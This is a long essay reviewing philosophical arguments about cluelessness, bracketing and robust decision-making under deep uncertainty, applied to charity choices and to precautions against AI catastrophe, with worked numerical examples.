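Mogensen gives reasons to think that, for almost any attempt to do good, we cannot tell whether it would help or harm. He compares the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on average to give a seriously ill child a special experience, with the Against Malaria Foundation, which GiveWell estimated in 2018 could save the life of a child under five for about $4,500. Saving a life matters more than granting a wish, even one as lovely as letting a boy who had been treated for leukaemia spend a day fighting crime in San Francisco beside an actor dressed as Batman.

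But these direct effects are a tiny part of what a donation does. The children the nets save affect population, the environment, economic growth and the pace of invention, and through these they probably change the risk of human extinction by some minute amount. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that lowering that risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. On that estimate, saving one life is worth about as much as lowering the risk by one in ten thousand trillion. A donation that saved one child but raised the risk by more than that would do more harm than good, and nobody can tell whether a donation raises or lowers the risk by such tiny amounts.

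Mogensen then argues that differences in expected value between the two charities depend almost entirely on such long-run effects, and that the evidence about these effects is so thin and mixed that a reasonable person's set of probabilities will include some on which Make-A-Wish does more good. Maximality rules out an option only if another beats it on every probability in the set. Mogensen concludes that, under this rule, a person who cares only about doing the most good may give to either charity.

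He expects the same to be true of work on the dangers of AI. Nobody has good evidence that such work improves the long-run future, and none is coming, because the results take too long to appear. People have to rely on intuition instead, which has a poor record on questions where they can check it.

The second step is the weak point. Mogensen admits that he can't prove the probabilities must be so spread out, and says his argument rests largely on intuition. The step also seems weaker for AI than for bednets. Any effect of bednets on extinction is a side effect, and we have no reason to expect it to lower the risk rather than raise it. But people choose a precaution against AI because they expect it to lower that risk. They may be wrong, but they have some reason to think it will help.

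Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work to reduce AI risk would be expected to save as little as one life per $100,000. If they're right, the expected effect of that work is positive throughout the set.

Mogensen claims only that nobody can rule out maximality, not that it is correct. He is inclined to think that the usual priorities of people who try to do the most good are right, but he lacks a decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain everyone is.

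### The unawareness argument

Anthony DiGiovanni goes further in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments* (June 2026). He starts from unawareness, which means not having thought of some possible outcomes, or having thought of them only in rough outline. Unawareness can reverse a decision. For example, someone who had never heard that an AI might not share human goals could sensibly want to build superintelligence as fast as possible to help against other dangers.

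DiGiovanni is concerned with one kind of reason for preferring an action, an impartial comparison of all its possible consequences for everyone, however distant. His argument has three premises:

1. The normative premise. To justify preferring A to B on impartial grounds, it isn't enough that A looks good by some rule of thumb. We need in some sense to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
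2. The conceptual premise. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no argument for expecting that our idealised self would rank A above B, below it or level with it. We shouldn't give the actions precise expected values, and we shouldn't always force ourselves to guess which is better.
3. The empirical premise. Our understanding of the consequences of any two actions really is that coarse.

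He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. This conclusion is broader than Mogensen's, and it assumes less because it doesn't depend on representing beliefs as sets of probabilities. Asked in the comments how widely it applies, he said that people are "probably" clueless about every pair of actions currently, and that much better evidence and theories might change that.

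Greaves and MacAskill answer that unawareness is only more uncertainty, because in both unawareness and ordinary uncertainty we lack information about the outcomes but can still weigh up possibilities. DiGiovanni thinks the two differ because a person who is merely uncertain can say what the possibilities are. A gambler doesn't know which horse will win but knows what each result would pay. The phrase "a future shaped by superintelligence" covers both wonderful and terrible futures, so someone asked to value it has to make up a value before assigning a probability.

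Most people will object to the empirical premise, since the argument seems to undermine everyday decisions too. Nobody foresees every consequence of changing jobs, but people still have reasons to prefer one job to another. Richard Ngo raised a version of this worry. DiGiovanni replies that in ordinary life we understand roughly how our actions work and have often succeeded at similar things, so filling in the missing details differently wouldn't change which option we prefer. He thinks both advantages disappear when the aim is to improve the whole future, including what happens after superintelligence or the settlement of space. Here people have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of what would help. They also tend to find the hypotheses that interest them, so the ones they have found may not be typical.

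*The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in a competition for critiques of the argument, suggests testing this premise by starting with an idealised choice about a catastrophe, where the better option is clear, and adding realistic complications until the preference becomes arbitrary. If we reach some real choices before that point, the conclusion is too broad. Another entry, Ben West's *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, interprets past reversals differently. When someone points out a consideration we had missed, we often already knew the relevant facts but hadn't put them together. West therefore treats our estimates as the latest output of a reasoner with limited computing power. On this view, a reversal is a reason to keep calculating, and it is less obvious that we should suspend judgment in the meantime.

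### A case study in AI safety

To show how the problem affects AI, DiGiovanni modelled one line of AI safety research. He sorted the long-run future into four kinds, depending on whether rogue AI, benevolent humans, malevolent humans or something else ends up shaping it. The effect of the research is the change it makes to the probability of each future, multiplied by that future's value, and added up. He then tried different inputs from ranges that he calls "wild guesses". In one pair of results, only one number changes:

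| What shapes the future | Change in probability | Value, first case | Value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Net effect of the research | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

In both cases, the research cuts the chance of a rogue AI future by two percentage points, as its supporters want. But the research goes from good to bad when the assumed value of a future shaped by benevolent humans falls from 2.0 to 0.2. It breaks even when that value is 1.42, about twice the value the model assigns to rogue AI.

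The net effect in the model can also change sign without any change in values. In a second pair, it moves from +0.0005 to −0.0045 because the research makes rogue AI slightly more likely instead of less, and takes more probability away from the "anything else" futures. In a third, it moves from +0.0010 to −0.0003 because most of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to "anything else" instead of benevolent humans.

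These reversals depend on unusual valuations. Hardly anyone who fears AI would give a future shaped by rogue AI a value of 0.7 when one shaped by benevolent humans might be worth only 0.2. If we set the value of the rogue AI future to zero, the research has a positive value in both columns of the table. But any value above 0.09 makes the second column negative again, and someone who gives equal weight to all minds, including artificial ones, can't easily rule out a value that low.

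The case study shows that acting can either help or harm, depending on which values are chosen from ranges that DiGiovanni finds reasonable. It doesn't show how much of those ranges leads to harm, and he would reject that question because he thinks any way of weighting the cases would be arbitrary. The model is built on wild guesses, so it can't settle the matter for readers who already think the ranges are too wide.

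### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

A common reply is that effects nobody can foresee are as likely to be good as bad, so we can ignore them and consider only the effects we can estimate. DiGiovanni quotes MacAskill giving this reply. Mogensen notes that Tyler Cowen argued in 2006 that unforeseeable effects very probably cancel out.

The balance would have to be remarkably exact. Suppose the visible effect of an action is a benefit of 1 unit, and its unknown effects come to either +1,000 or −1,000. At even odds they cancel. But if the chance of the bad result is 50.05% instead of 50%, the unknown effects have an expected value of −1 and wipe out the visible benefit:

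1,000 × 49.95% − 1,000 × 50.05% = −1

DiGiovanni argues that not knowing which way the unknown effects point is no reason to think they balance this precisely. Discovering a new consequence should change our beliefs about the ones still hidden, which breaks the symmetry. One commenter, Robi Rahman, called this great news and said that if we have information about the direction of our errors, we should correct for it and act. DiGiovanni answered that we do have information, but it points in several directions and nobody knows how to combine it.

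Cancelling is most plausible for effects like the imagined dictators in Greaves's story of the old lady, where the same story fits both actions. It doesn't help much with the precaution in the worked example. There we can name one way the precaution might help and a different way it might backfire, by making a company complacent, so we have to weigh them.

In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, Richard Chappell (2026) goes beyond the claim that unknown effects cancel out. He proposes that an action's visible value positively predicts its long-run value. There are exceptions, but he thinks it would be strange to expect most short-term goods to turn out badly. In the example above, a 50.05% chance that the unknown effects are good would double the visible benefit, so even a very weak correlation would matter a great deal if the principle is true. But a very weak correlation in the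 other direction would undermine it. A commenter raised the awkward case of human survival, which currently involves enormous suffering for farmed animals.

### In defence of best guesses

Even if nothing cancels out, we might still go with our best guess. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that everyone has to choose, so they should put numbers on their uncertainty, however uncomfortable that feels. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose doesn't give anyone an impartial reason for the choice. This seems right, since someone forced to pick one of two sealed envelopes will pick one, but that doesn't make it the better one.

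Lewis offers a stronger defence: good forecasters beat chance on hard political questions, so he thinks their guesses about which actions do more good should also be better than nothing. That may be enough if we only need a slight advantage over a coin toss. DiGiovanni objects that nobody has direct evidence of such an advantage in judging total consequences, and that our intuitions about them might track something else, such as which ideas happen to occur to us. A record in political forecasting is still some evidence, though, and the case for best guesses is stronger when the question is closer to those forecasters have practised on. Those questions are fairly similar to whether a testing law would drive AI companies abroad within five years, but not to whether it would improve the next million years.

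Chappell thinks that people with worries like DiGiovanni's confuse difficulty with cluelessness. To declare cluelessness is to claim that nobody could realistically reach a reasonable answer, which is much stronger than saying that the question is difficult and you haven't answered it yet. He also argues that there may be a right credence even if we have no procedure for finding it. Philosophers have no reliable procedure for finding philosophical truths either, but most of them still hold philosophical beliefs. Chappell is more confident that starting a nuclear war would be bad, all things considered, than that DiGiovanni's premises are all true.

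A commenter asked Richard Chappell to imagine an "Anti-Richard" who thinks that a nuclear war might reduce later dangers by leaving the survivors more peaceful, and who is just as amazed as Chappell that anyone disagrees. The commenter asked why we should trust Chappell's judgment over Anti-Richard's. Chappell replied that one can ask this about any belief, including the belief that the future will resemble the past, and that we can only look at the claims and decide which is more credible.

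Both have a point. If disagreement with an imaginary opponent were enough to make us suspend judgment, we would have to suspend it about everything. But we have good reasons to trust most of our judgments, and those reasons don't apply here. For example, someone who is wrong about the strength of a bridge will find out, whereas nobody will ever find out whether they were right about all the consequences of a nuclear war.

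Chappell also challenges the normative premise, using an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Two bags each contain a holiday ticket, one for the Alps and one for the beach, and you can't rank the two holidays even if someone adds $20 to one of them. You don't know which ticket is in which bag, but the bag on the right also contains $20. Surely you should take that bag, although you know you would have no preference if you looked inside. If so, we can have good reason to prefer an option without expecting that we would still prefer it if we knew more.

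The example works because everything you know about the two bags is the same except for the $20. AI policy choices differ because the arguments for a precaution aren't the same as the arguments against it. Such a choice would be more like the bags if the unknown effects cancelled out, so the example can't replace an argument that they do.

DiGiovanni points out that someone who defends relying on best guesses can't ignore far-fetched considerations, because a best guess about all the consequences has to include them. He thinks defenders of work on AI risk have mostly not explained how that work does more good than harm once everything is included.

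### Thornley's coin

From 17 to 23 August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held an event for criticism of the unawareness argument (*Cluelessness Critiques Week*, 2026). The event's competition drew 76 essays, including Vinding's on graded preferences. First prize went to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argues that the argument's conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true.

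Thornley imagines a statement so obscure that the reasonable credences in it run from below 1% to above 99%. We can choose a bet that saves 100 lives if the statement is true, a bet that saves 100 lives if it is false, or an option that saves one life for certain. Neither bet is better than the certain option at every reasonable credence. At a credence of 0.5%, for example, the first bet saves only half a life in expectation. So the normative premise doesn't justify preferring either bet to the certain option. But the certain option isn't the best of the three at any credence, and Thornley thinks it would be wrong to choose it.

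If we toss a fair coin to decide which bet to take, we save 50 lives in expectation whatever the credence is. The third option saves only one life, so the toss is better on every probability in the set, and even DiGiovanni should say we are justified in preferring it. Thornley generalises this with a theorem from game theory. Under standard assumptions, if no probability in the set makes an option the best, some lottery over the other options beats it on every probability in the set.

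The same reasoning can turn sign uncertainty against doing nothing. Suppose there are two possible precautions, each costing 1 unit, and two theories about AI companies. On one theory, helping a careful company stay ahead cuts the risk by 10% and pressing it to slow down raises the risk by 5%. On the other theory, these effects are the other way round. Neither precaution is sure to be better than doing nothing. But a coin toss between them cuts the risk by 2.5% on average, whichever theory is true:

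expected gain = 1,000 × p × 2.5% − 1 = 25p − 1

If p is between 5% and 20%, this is between 0.25 and 4 units. The toss is better than doing nothing for every p in that range, even though we have no idea which precaution works.

Thornley tried to rule out a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish this way. He argued that no amount of reflection could make giving $5 look better than both giving $4.99 and giving $5.01. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't make $5 worse than either amount, since all three could be tied, and Thornley accepted that the test fails. The remaining test is whether the donation could be best, or joint best, among everything we could do. He thinks it couldn't, but says this is much harder to check.

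Mogensen noted a related possibility in 2019. If bednets do harm because they increase the population, then family planning programmes should do more good than Make-A-Wish, so granting wishes might never be the best option. But he wasn't sure that any available programme would work well enough without causing harm of its own. The AI example depends on a similar assumption, that each precaution does good whenever the other does harm. If both could do harm at once, choosing between them by coin toss might do harm too.

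Clifton, who judged the competition with Mogensen and DiGiovanni, called Thornley's argument "really neat" but didn't change his mind about cluelessness. According to Aldred and Tremlett, his main concern is that being best on a single probability function is very weak support for an action, and he doesn't want it to override other moral views. Staying in a job at a relatively responsible AI company, for example, might be best on one function but terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. He also doubts that we can tell which options are never best, and that we have to prefer the coin toss. Once the coin has landed on a precaution, taking it is no longer better than doing nothing on every probability function, so we would have no impartial reason to go through with it.

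Thornley accepts that other moral considerations might outweigh his rule. He advises choosing an option that is best on some probability function in the set, which in practice could be the one we would give if forced to name numbers. This is close to acting on a best guess, although someone could use a different function for each decision and would have no grounds for claiming to have found the best option.

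The judges also held back a separate prize of up to $50,000, because none of the essays had significantly changed their minds. This is some evidence that the problem is hard, but one of the three judges was assessing criticism of his own argument. The prize is still open.

### Doing nothing is an action too

The unawareness argument does not justify ignoring AI risk. It applies to every pair of actions, so it gives us no more impartial reason to do nothing than to take a precaution. It also undercuts the impartial case for building AI quickly, because the cures and wealth that AI might bring would also have long-run effects that nobody can weigh.

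Maximin's preference for inaction in the worked example depends on the starting point, as its result did when we applied it to gains. Suppose instead that a country already has the precaution, and that repealing it would save 1 unit but might raise the risk by 10% or cut it by 5%. The worst case is then a loss of 220 units with repeal and 201 without, so maximin favours keeping the precaution.

The argument also doesn't rule out other moral reasons. DiGiovanni says that reasons such as avoiding dishonesty and acting with compassion can guide us even if we are clueless about total consequences. A company that has promised to test its systems has a reason to test them, whatever the total consequences. A government has duties to the people who live under it, and most people don't want AI to kill their children. Someone with these aims doesn't need to compare the value of a human future with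 that of a future shaped by machines, the comparison that reversed the sign in the first pair of the case study.

People may still be unsure whether a particular precaution will backfire, for example by making a company complacent. But that depends on how people and organisations behave over a few years, which researchers can study. They can compare what companies release before and after adopting a safeguard, or try it at one company before requiring it everywhere. DiGiovanni warns that the arrival of superintelligence may be so unfamiliar that even near-term judgments about it fail. That is a good reason to distrust a precaution whose benefits depend on what happens after superintelligence arrives, but a much weaker reason to distrust a test that could stop a dangerous system from being released next year.

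## May effects we cannot judge be left out of the decision?

Researchers may be able to study what a safety test does over the next few years, but nobody can say what it does over the next million. Most people decide on the near-term effects and ignore the rest without noticing. But the ignored effects may be much larger, and being unable to judge them doesn't mean they make no difference. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact defence of this habit, which it calls bracketing. To bracket is to decide only on those effects of an action about which one is not clueless. DiGiovanni, who makes the unawareness argument, co-wrote the paper.

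### Two ways to bracket

Kollin and colleagues begin with Mogensen's choice between malaria nets and wishes for sick children. In their simplified version, a net is worth 10 to the child it saves and a wish is worth 1 to the child who gets it. Future people lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% if the money goes to wishes, but could be anywhere from 30% to 80% if it goes to nets. The total expected value is then 6 for wishes and between −60 and 15 for nets, so maximality permits either. If the effects on future people were left out, maximality would require choosing nets, because a net would be worth 10 and a wish only 1.

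The paper gives two rules for deciding whom to leave out. In both, a comparison is clear if every probability in the representor supports it.

- Bottom-up bracketing looks at people one at a time. It drops everyone for whom the comparison is unclear, then adds up the expected welfare of the rest.
- Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups whose combined welfare gives a clear comparison, meaning groups that nobody else could join without making it unclear. It prefers an option that is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one.

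Both rules lead to choosing the nets. To see how they can give different results, suppose Ann, Bob and Cat will live with either policy A or policy B, and nobody has any idea how likely some event is, so its probability could be anything from 0% to 100%.

| | Ann | Bob | Cat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, if the event happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, if it doesn't | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, if the event happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
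| B, if it doesn't | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Ann is better off with A whatever happens. Bob is better off with A only if the event's probability is above two thirds, and Cat only if it is below one third, so the comparison is unclear for both of them. Bottom-up bracketing leaves out Bob and Cat and favors A because Ann is better off with it. Top-down bracketing favors B because the comparison for the whole group is clear, at 20 against 11.

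Bottom-up bracketing therefore violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option with a higher total in every possible state of the world is better. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason. They considered a patch that compares overall totals when it is clear which option does better, and uses bottom-up bracketing otherwise. But if a fourth person's prospects are uncertain enough to make the overall comparison unclear, the patch chooses A again, even though Bob and Cat together still clearly do better with B.

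The top-down version also has an odd consequence. If we add Dan, whose prospects are the same as Ann's, it favours A for Ann and Bob as a pair and for Cat and Dan as a pair, but B for all four together. Kollin and colleagues accept this, because the strong reason for B appears only when Bob and Cat are in the same group.

### Going round in circles

Both versions can also rank three options in a cycle. In the paper's example there are two people, here called Eve and Finn, and again an event whose probability could be anything:

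| Option | Eve | Finn, if the event happens | Finn, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

We cannot tell whether Finn does better with X or Y, so Eve's outcome decides, and she does better with X. Her outcome also decides between Y and Z, in favour of Y. But Finn does better with Z than with X by at least 8, which outweighs Eve's loss of 2. So X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X.

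This exposes bracketing to a money pump. Suppose someone who uses bracketing has X and can swap it for X−, which is slightly worse for both people. If this person refuses, they will be offered Y, and if they refuse Y, they will be offered Z. They can foresee that they would take Z over X at the last step. Refusing Y would therefore lead to Z, and they would take Y over Z. So their first choice is between X− and Y, and they choose X− for the same reason they would choose X over Y. They end up with X− when they could have kept X by refusing every swap.

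Kollin and colleagues reply that total welfare should come first whenever it is clear. A person should rule out every plan that involves choosing something with a clearly lower total than another available plan, and bracket only among the plans that remain. Z has a clearly higher total than X or X−, which leaves Y and Z. Eve does better with Y, so the person refuses X− and takes Y.

This stops the pump, but it means the person chooses Y over X−, even though bracketing ranks X− above Y when it compares just those two. The authors also aren't confident that they have found the best rule for a series of choices, because theirs may fail to recommend gathering information that would make an unclear comparison clear. That is a serious gap for AI policy, where many proposals are for research.

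### Who counts as one person?

*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026), shared second place in the August 2026 competition with Vinding's essay on graded preferences. It defends bottom-up bracketing by arguing that altruistic reasons come from individual people. Given what we know, Ann can object to B, but neither Bob nor Cat has grounds to object to either policy. Choosing B anyway means overriding the only person with a complaint for the sake of a total that nobody experiences.

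Impartial Partially borrows an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan to show that totals can hide what matters. In it, there are infinitely many people, one at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If each of them becomes 100 units better off, there is still exactly one person at every level, so someone who looks only at the list of levels sees no improvement, though everyone's life is better. The example shows that it matters who gets what, but not that we should ignore Bob and Cat when we know that one of them will gain 20 from policy B.

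Aldred and Tremlett report that Mogensen, one of the judges, pressed this point. Suppose "Twiggy" names whoever would end up at 20 under B. If we list the people as Ann, Twiggy and the remaining person, policy A gives them 1, 0 and 10 for certain, and B gives them 0, 20 and 0. Nobody's comparison is unclear any more, so bottom-up bracketing now chooses B, even though we have changed only the way we pick people out.

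We have only descriptions of most future people, whose existence may depend on what we do, so one could not dismiss "Twiggy" just for being a description and not a person. Clifton raised this problem in a comment on the essay. Suppose Alice will have a happy life if we choose one option and will never be born if we choose the other. If not existing counts as zero welfare for her, she counts in favour of the first option, but countless other possible people count in favour of the second, and we again cannot tell which is better. If her comparison is unclear instead, the theory leaves her out, which fits poorly with its concern for each individual. Impartial Partially answered that when possible people give strong reasons for both options, having no verdict may be correct.

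In *Bracketing cluelessness*, an overview of the paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, Clifton (2025) suggests bracketing regions of space and time instead of people. A region in the far future might contain a happy person whichever option we choose, though probably a different one, so we cannot tell which option is better there and we leave the region out of the decision. This would give more guidance, but he admits it is hard to believe that regions matter morally. DiGiovanni thinks moments in a person's life are more plausible units than whole people. He doubts that any well-motivated version of bracketing will give guidance, because even malaria nets are good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

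### Leaving out moral views

In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025), DiGiovanni also applies bracketing to something other than people. The paper addresses the problem that someone who can't compare total consequences can't use them to condemn any act, even kicking a puppy. The kick might so outrage a bystander who works in AI safety that they work harder and prevent human extinction, or it might have the opposite effect.

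Most people give some weight to other moral views, and these clearly forbid the kick. But a weighted average of all the views may still give no answer. If someone puts 90% of their weight on impartial concern for total consequences, the range of possible values under that view is so wide that the other views can't decide the average. DiGiovanni proposes finding the largest groups of views that together give a verdict, and setting aside the views that would prevent one. Suppose the other 10% is split between following one's conscience and bracketing the effects on everyone except the puppy. Under this proposal, the person should not kick the puppy, because both of those views forbid it.

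DiGiovanni's rule differs from letting each view vote on which options are acceptable, because it can still account for how much is at stake under the views it keeps. With voting, a person who is 51% sure that shrimp hardly matter would eat them for a small pleasure, despite a 49% chance that this is a serious wrong.

The rule doesn't fully avoid the problem of what to count as one unit, though. In an example from Kuutti Lappalainen, an engineer finds a dangerous flaw in a product and can either leak it to the press or report it internally. If she treats her morality as two views, a mildly partial concern for consequences and an ethics of virtue, the rule permits either option. If she splits each view into two, the rule permits only one, although her values are the same.

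### Why bracketing favours near-term causes

Mogensen argued that when probabilities span wide ranges, the vast stakes of the far future make most comparisons of total effects unclear. Kollin and colleagues think bracketing turns attention back to the near term. We generally know more about how our actions affect people in the near future than in the distant future, so bracketing tends to leave out the distant people and base the decision on near-term effects.

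People who prioritise the far future often reply that some events would fix its course, and that we can tell which of these would be good and which, like human extinction, would be bad. Kollin and colleagues answer that we may still not know how our actions affect the chance of such an event. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a weapon, and warnings about catastrophe might give malicious people ideas.

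The paper discusses AI only in this context. It quotes the claim by Greaves and MacAskill that no reasonable probabilities make work on AI risk nearly worthless, and calls their confidence unjustified. It doesn't separately consider what an AI catastrophe would do to people alive today.

A reader of Clifton's overview raised that question, pointing out that AI might soon kill the people whom malaria nets save. DiGiovanni replied that a high risk to living people isn't enough. We would also need to know that a particular project lowers the risk, which he doubts, and that it does more for the people we count than the alternatives do. If we set aside the far future, he expects work on AI risk to struggle to compete with the best projects for animals.

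### A catastrophe for people now alive

His two conditions are reasonable, but they concern which project to choose and don't make the danger to living people part of the far future. The rest of the argument here is an inference from the definitions of bracketing, and Kollin and colleagues don't make it.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units for people now alive, as in the worked example, and a further loss of 99,000 for later generations. The action threshold for the precaution would then be 0.01%. Now suppose we can't tell whether humanity's survival would be good or bad for later generations, so the catastrophe's effect on them could be anywhere from a loss of 99,000 units to a gain of 99,000. If p is 5%, the precaution's total gain is anywhere from −491 to +499 units. If we leave out later generations, the precaution has a clear gain of 4 units for people now alive.

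Bracketing therefore raises the threshold for action from 0.01% back to 1%. That matters a great deal to someone whose case for action rests on the lost future. But the threshold is still low, because billions of living people have a lot to lose, and a danger with a probability of several percent exceeds it. A commenter on *Bottom-Up Bracketing* objected that nobody knows whether a small benefit, such as eating a tasty snack, improves someone's life as a whole, but this objection has little force when the benefit is survival.

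The date of the catastrophe now matters more, because most of the victims in 2100 would be people who haven't been born yet. The expert panel's medians for 2050 are therefore more relevant, and they range from 1% under slow progress to 5% under rapid progress. Over that range, the precaution gains between 0 and 4 units, so bracketing requires the precaution. Including the superforecasters' 0.88% lowers the bottom of the range to −0.12 units and makes the comparison unclear.

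Bracketing deals badly with doubt about the size of the risk to living people. Suppose p could be anything from 0.12% to 20%, and the government funds the precaution with an equal charge on every person. We can't tell whether almost anyone would gain or lose overall, so bracketing ignores nearly the whole population. The exceptions are a few people so old that they expect to die before the danger arrives. They would pay the charge and get no benefit, so both versions of bracketing reject the precaution. If the government exempts children from the charge, the children clearly gain, and if they greatly outnumber the very old, bracketing favours the precaution. Everyone's safety shouldn't depend on who gets an exemption. Maximality at least leaves the choice open in both cases.

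DiGiovanni's first condition, that the project lowers the risk, still applies. If a precaution might also make AI more dangerous to people now alive, and the evidence doesn't show whether it helps or harms them more, the comparison becomes unclear for them too. Some living people might also die waiting for a cure if a precaution delays useful AI, so a safety test that causes little delay is easier to defend than a long halt.

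His second condition is less of an obstacle than it may seem, at least when the alternative is malaria nets. If there is a 1% chance of a disaster that kills 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, then removing a tenth of that risk would save 800,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many people with nets would cost $3.6 billion at GiveWell's 2018 estimate of about $4,500 per life, so the precaution would be the better buy if it cost less than that. If it removed only a ten-thousandth of the risk, it would have to cost less than $3.6 million. The comparison therefore depends on how well the precaution works, which can be investigated without a theory of the far future.

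Bracketing between moral views supports the same conclusion. If we cannot tell which option has better total consequences on the impartial view, the duties that governments and companies have to living people can decide the matter. Concern for the far future may still influence some choices. DiGiovanni finds it plausible that his rule favours near-term causes in general, but gives the example of someone whose friend works on safety at an AI company and urgently needs strategic advice. Giving advice sacrifices little by near-term standards, so he thinks one should give whatever advice is best on the far-future views.

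If bracketing is correct, it allows someone to ignore the long-run risks of AI when they are clueless about them. It doesn't allow them to ignore the danger to people alive today merely because the long run is unclear. They would also have to leave out AI's long-run benefits, so they couldn't justify a risk to living people by pointing to a flourishing civilisation that AI might create in a thousand years.

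## How can institutions decide without agreeing on a probability?

A cabinet or company board has to choose a policy even if its members disagree about p, how to represent their doubts, and whether the far future should count. They may not need to resolve these disagreements first, because people can support the same plan for different reasons. Analysts at the research institute RAND have been developing ways to find such plans since about 2000.

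### Testing a plan against many futures

Policy analysts usually predict the future first and then choose the policy that suits the prediction. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, argue that this causes gridlock when people fight over the forecast, and overconfidence when they accept one that turns out wrong. Their alternative, robust decision-making, starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails. It has four steps, which people repeat until they are satisfied:

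1. The decision-makers list their goals, the policies they might adopt and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, and record how each policy does.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate a policy's failures from its successes.
4. The decision-makers weigh the trade-offs, then either choose a policy or revise the list to deal with the failures and start again.

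In 2007 RAND tried this with a water agency in southern California whose 25-year plan had ignored climate change. In about 120 of 200 simulated futures the plan failed, meaning it cost at least 20% more than expected. The failures came when three conditions coincided: less rain and snow, less of that water reaching the aquifers, and unexpectedly large effects of climate change on imported water. When RAND added a check on supply and demand every five years, with corrections if the gap grew too large, failures fell to about 30. The agency also expanded its recycling and storage, which reduced failures to 25. According to Lempert and colleagues, even some ratepayers who doubted climate change came to support the plan.

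The method can also expose a hidden prediction. That same year, Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had no way to represent their uncertainty about whether a future Congress would compensate uninsured owners, so they assumed it would pay nothing and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied this assumption along with 16 others and found that almost any other level of compensation would have reversed the conclusion. Leaving AI catastrophe out of a cost-benefit analysis because nobody can estimate it is a similar mistake, since it amounts to setting p at zero.

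*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends robust decision-making for AI. We can apply a toy version to the precaution from the worked example. The table shows the precaution's net gain, 1,000 × p × e − 1, for four values of p and four of e, the fraction of the risk it removes. One value of e is negative because the precaution might backfire.

| | e = −5% | e = 1% | e = 5% | e = 10% |
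|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.12% | −1.06 | −0.99 | −0.94 | −0.88 |
| p = 2% | −2 | −0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| p = 5% | −3.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| p = 20% | −11 | 1 | 9 | 19 |

If a loss of more than half a unit counts as failure, the precaution fails in 8 of the 16 futures, either because the risk is tiny or because the precaution removes too little of it. We could therefore add a pilot at one company, costing 0.1 units, and go ahead only if the precaution turns out to remove at least 5% of the risk. If the pilot measures e correctly, only two failures remain, both at p = 0.12%. But we give up a gain of 1 unit in the future where p is 20% and e is 1%.

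A water agency has good models of rainfall and aquifers, but nobody has a comparable model of how people might lose control of AI. A full-scale analysis of AI risk would therefore mostly show what follows from the participants' own assumptions. That could still be useful to people who don't know which assumptions they disagree about.

### Good enough in most futures

Robust decision-making helps people frame a choice, but they still need a way to make it. Many of its users recommend robust satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes this as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

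In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) give robust satisficing a qualified defence. They compare it with other rules for the imaginary committee whose members each have a different probability. Under maximality, one member can keep an option permissible even if all the others object. Under maximin, only the most pessimistic member's view counts. Under robust satisficing, the committee chooses the option that the largest share of its members find acceptable.

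That share is hard to measure. Suppose p could be anything from 0.01% to 10%, and a member supports the precaution if p is above 1%. Values above 1% make up about 90% of the range in percentage points, but only a third of it in factors of ten. Choosing between these measures looks a lot like assigning weights to the probabilities, which robust satisficing was supposed to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest in reply that if the members aren't rival guesses at one correct probability, a measure of how many support the precaution isn't a probability that they are right. They are unsure how persuasive this is, and they find the objection harder to answer when analysts count futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one of the futures will happen.

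They make a better case for asking members what is good enough instead of what is best. Suppose 40% of the committee prefers a carbon tax and 60% prefers a tax combined with a subsidy. If someone splits the combined policy into two versions, each might be the favourite of only 30%, and the plain tax would win. Almost any policy can be split this way. The problem disappears if members approve every option that meets a fixed standard, since most who approve one version will also approve the other.

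RAND's analysts usually measure success by regret, which depends on the other options, so adding an option can change which existing ones count as good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard for this reason, and because regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. A runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, but in that case it would involve no regret.

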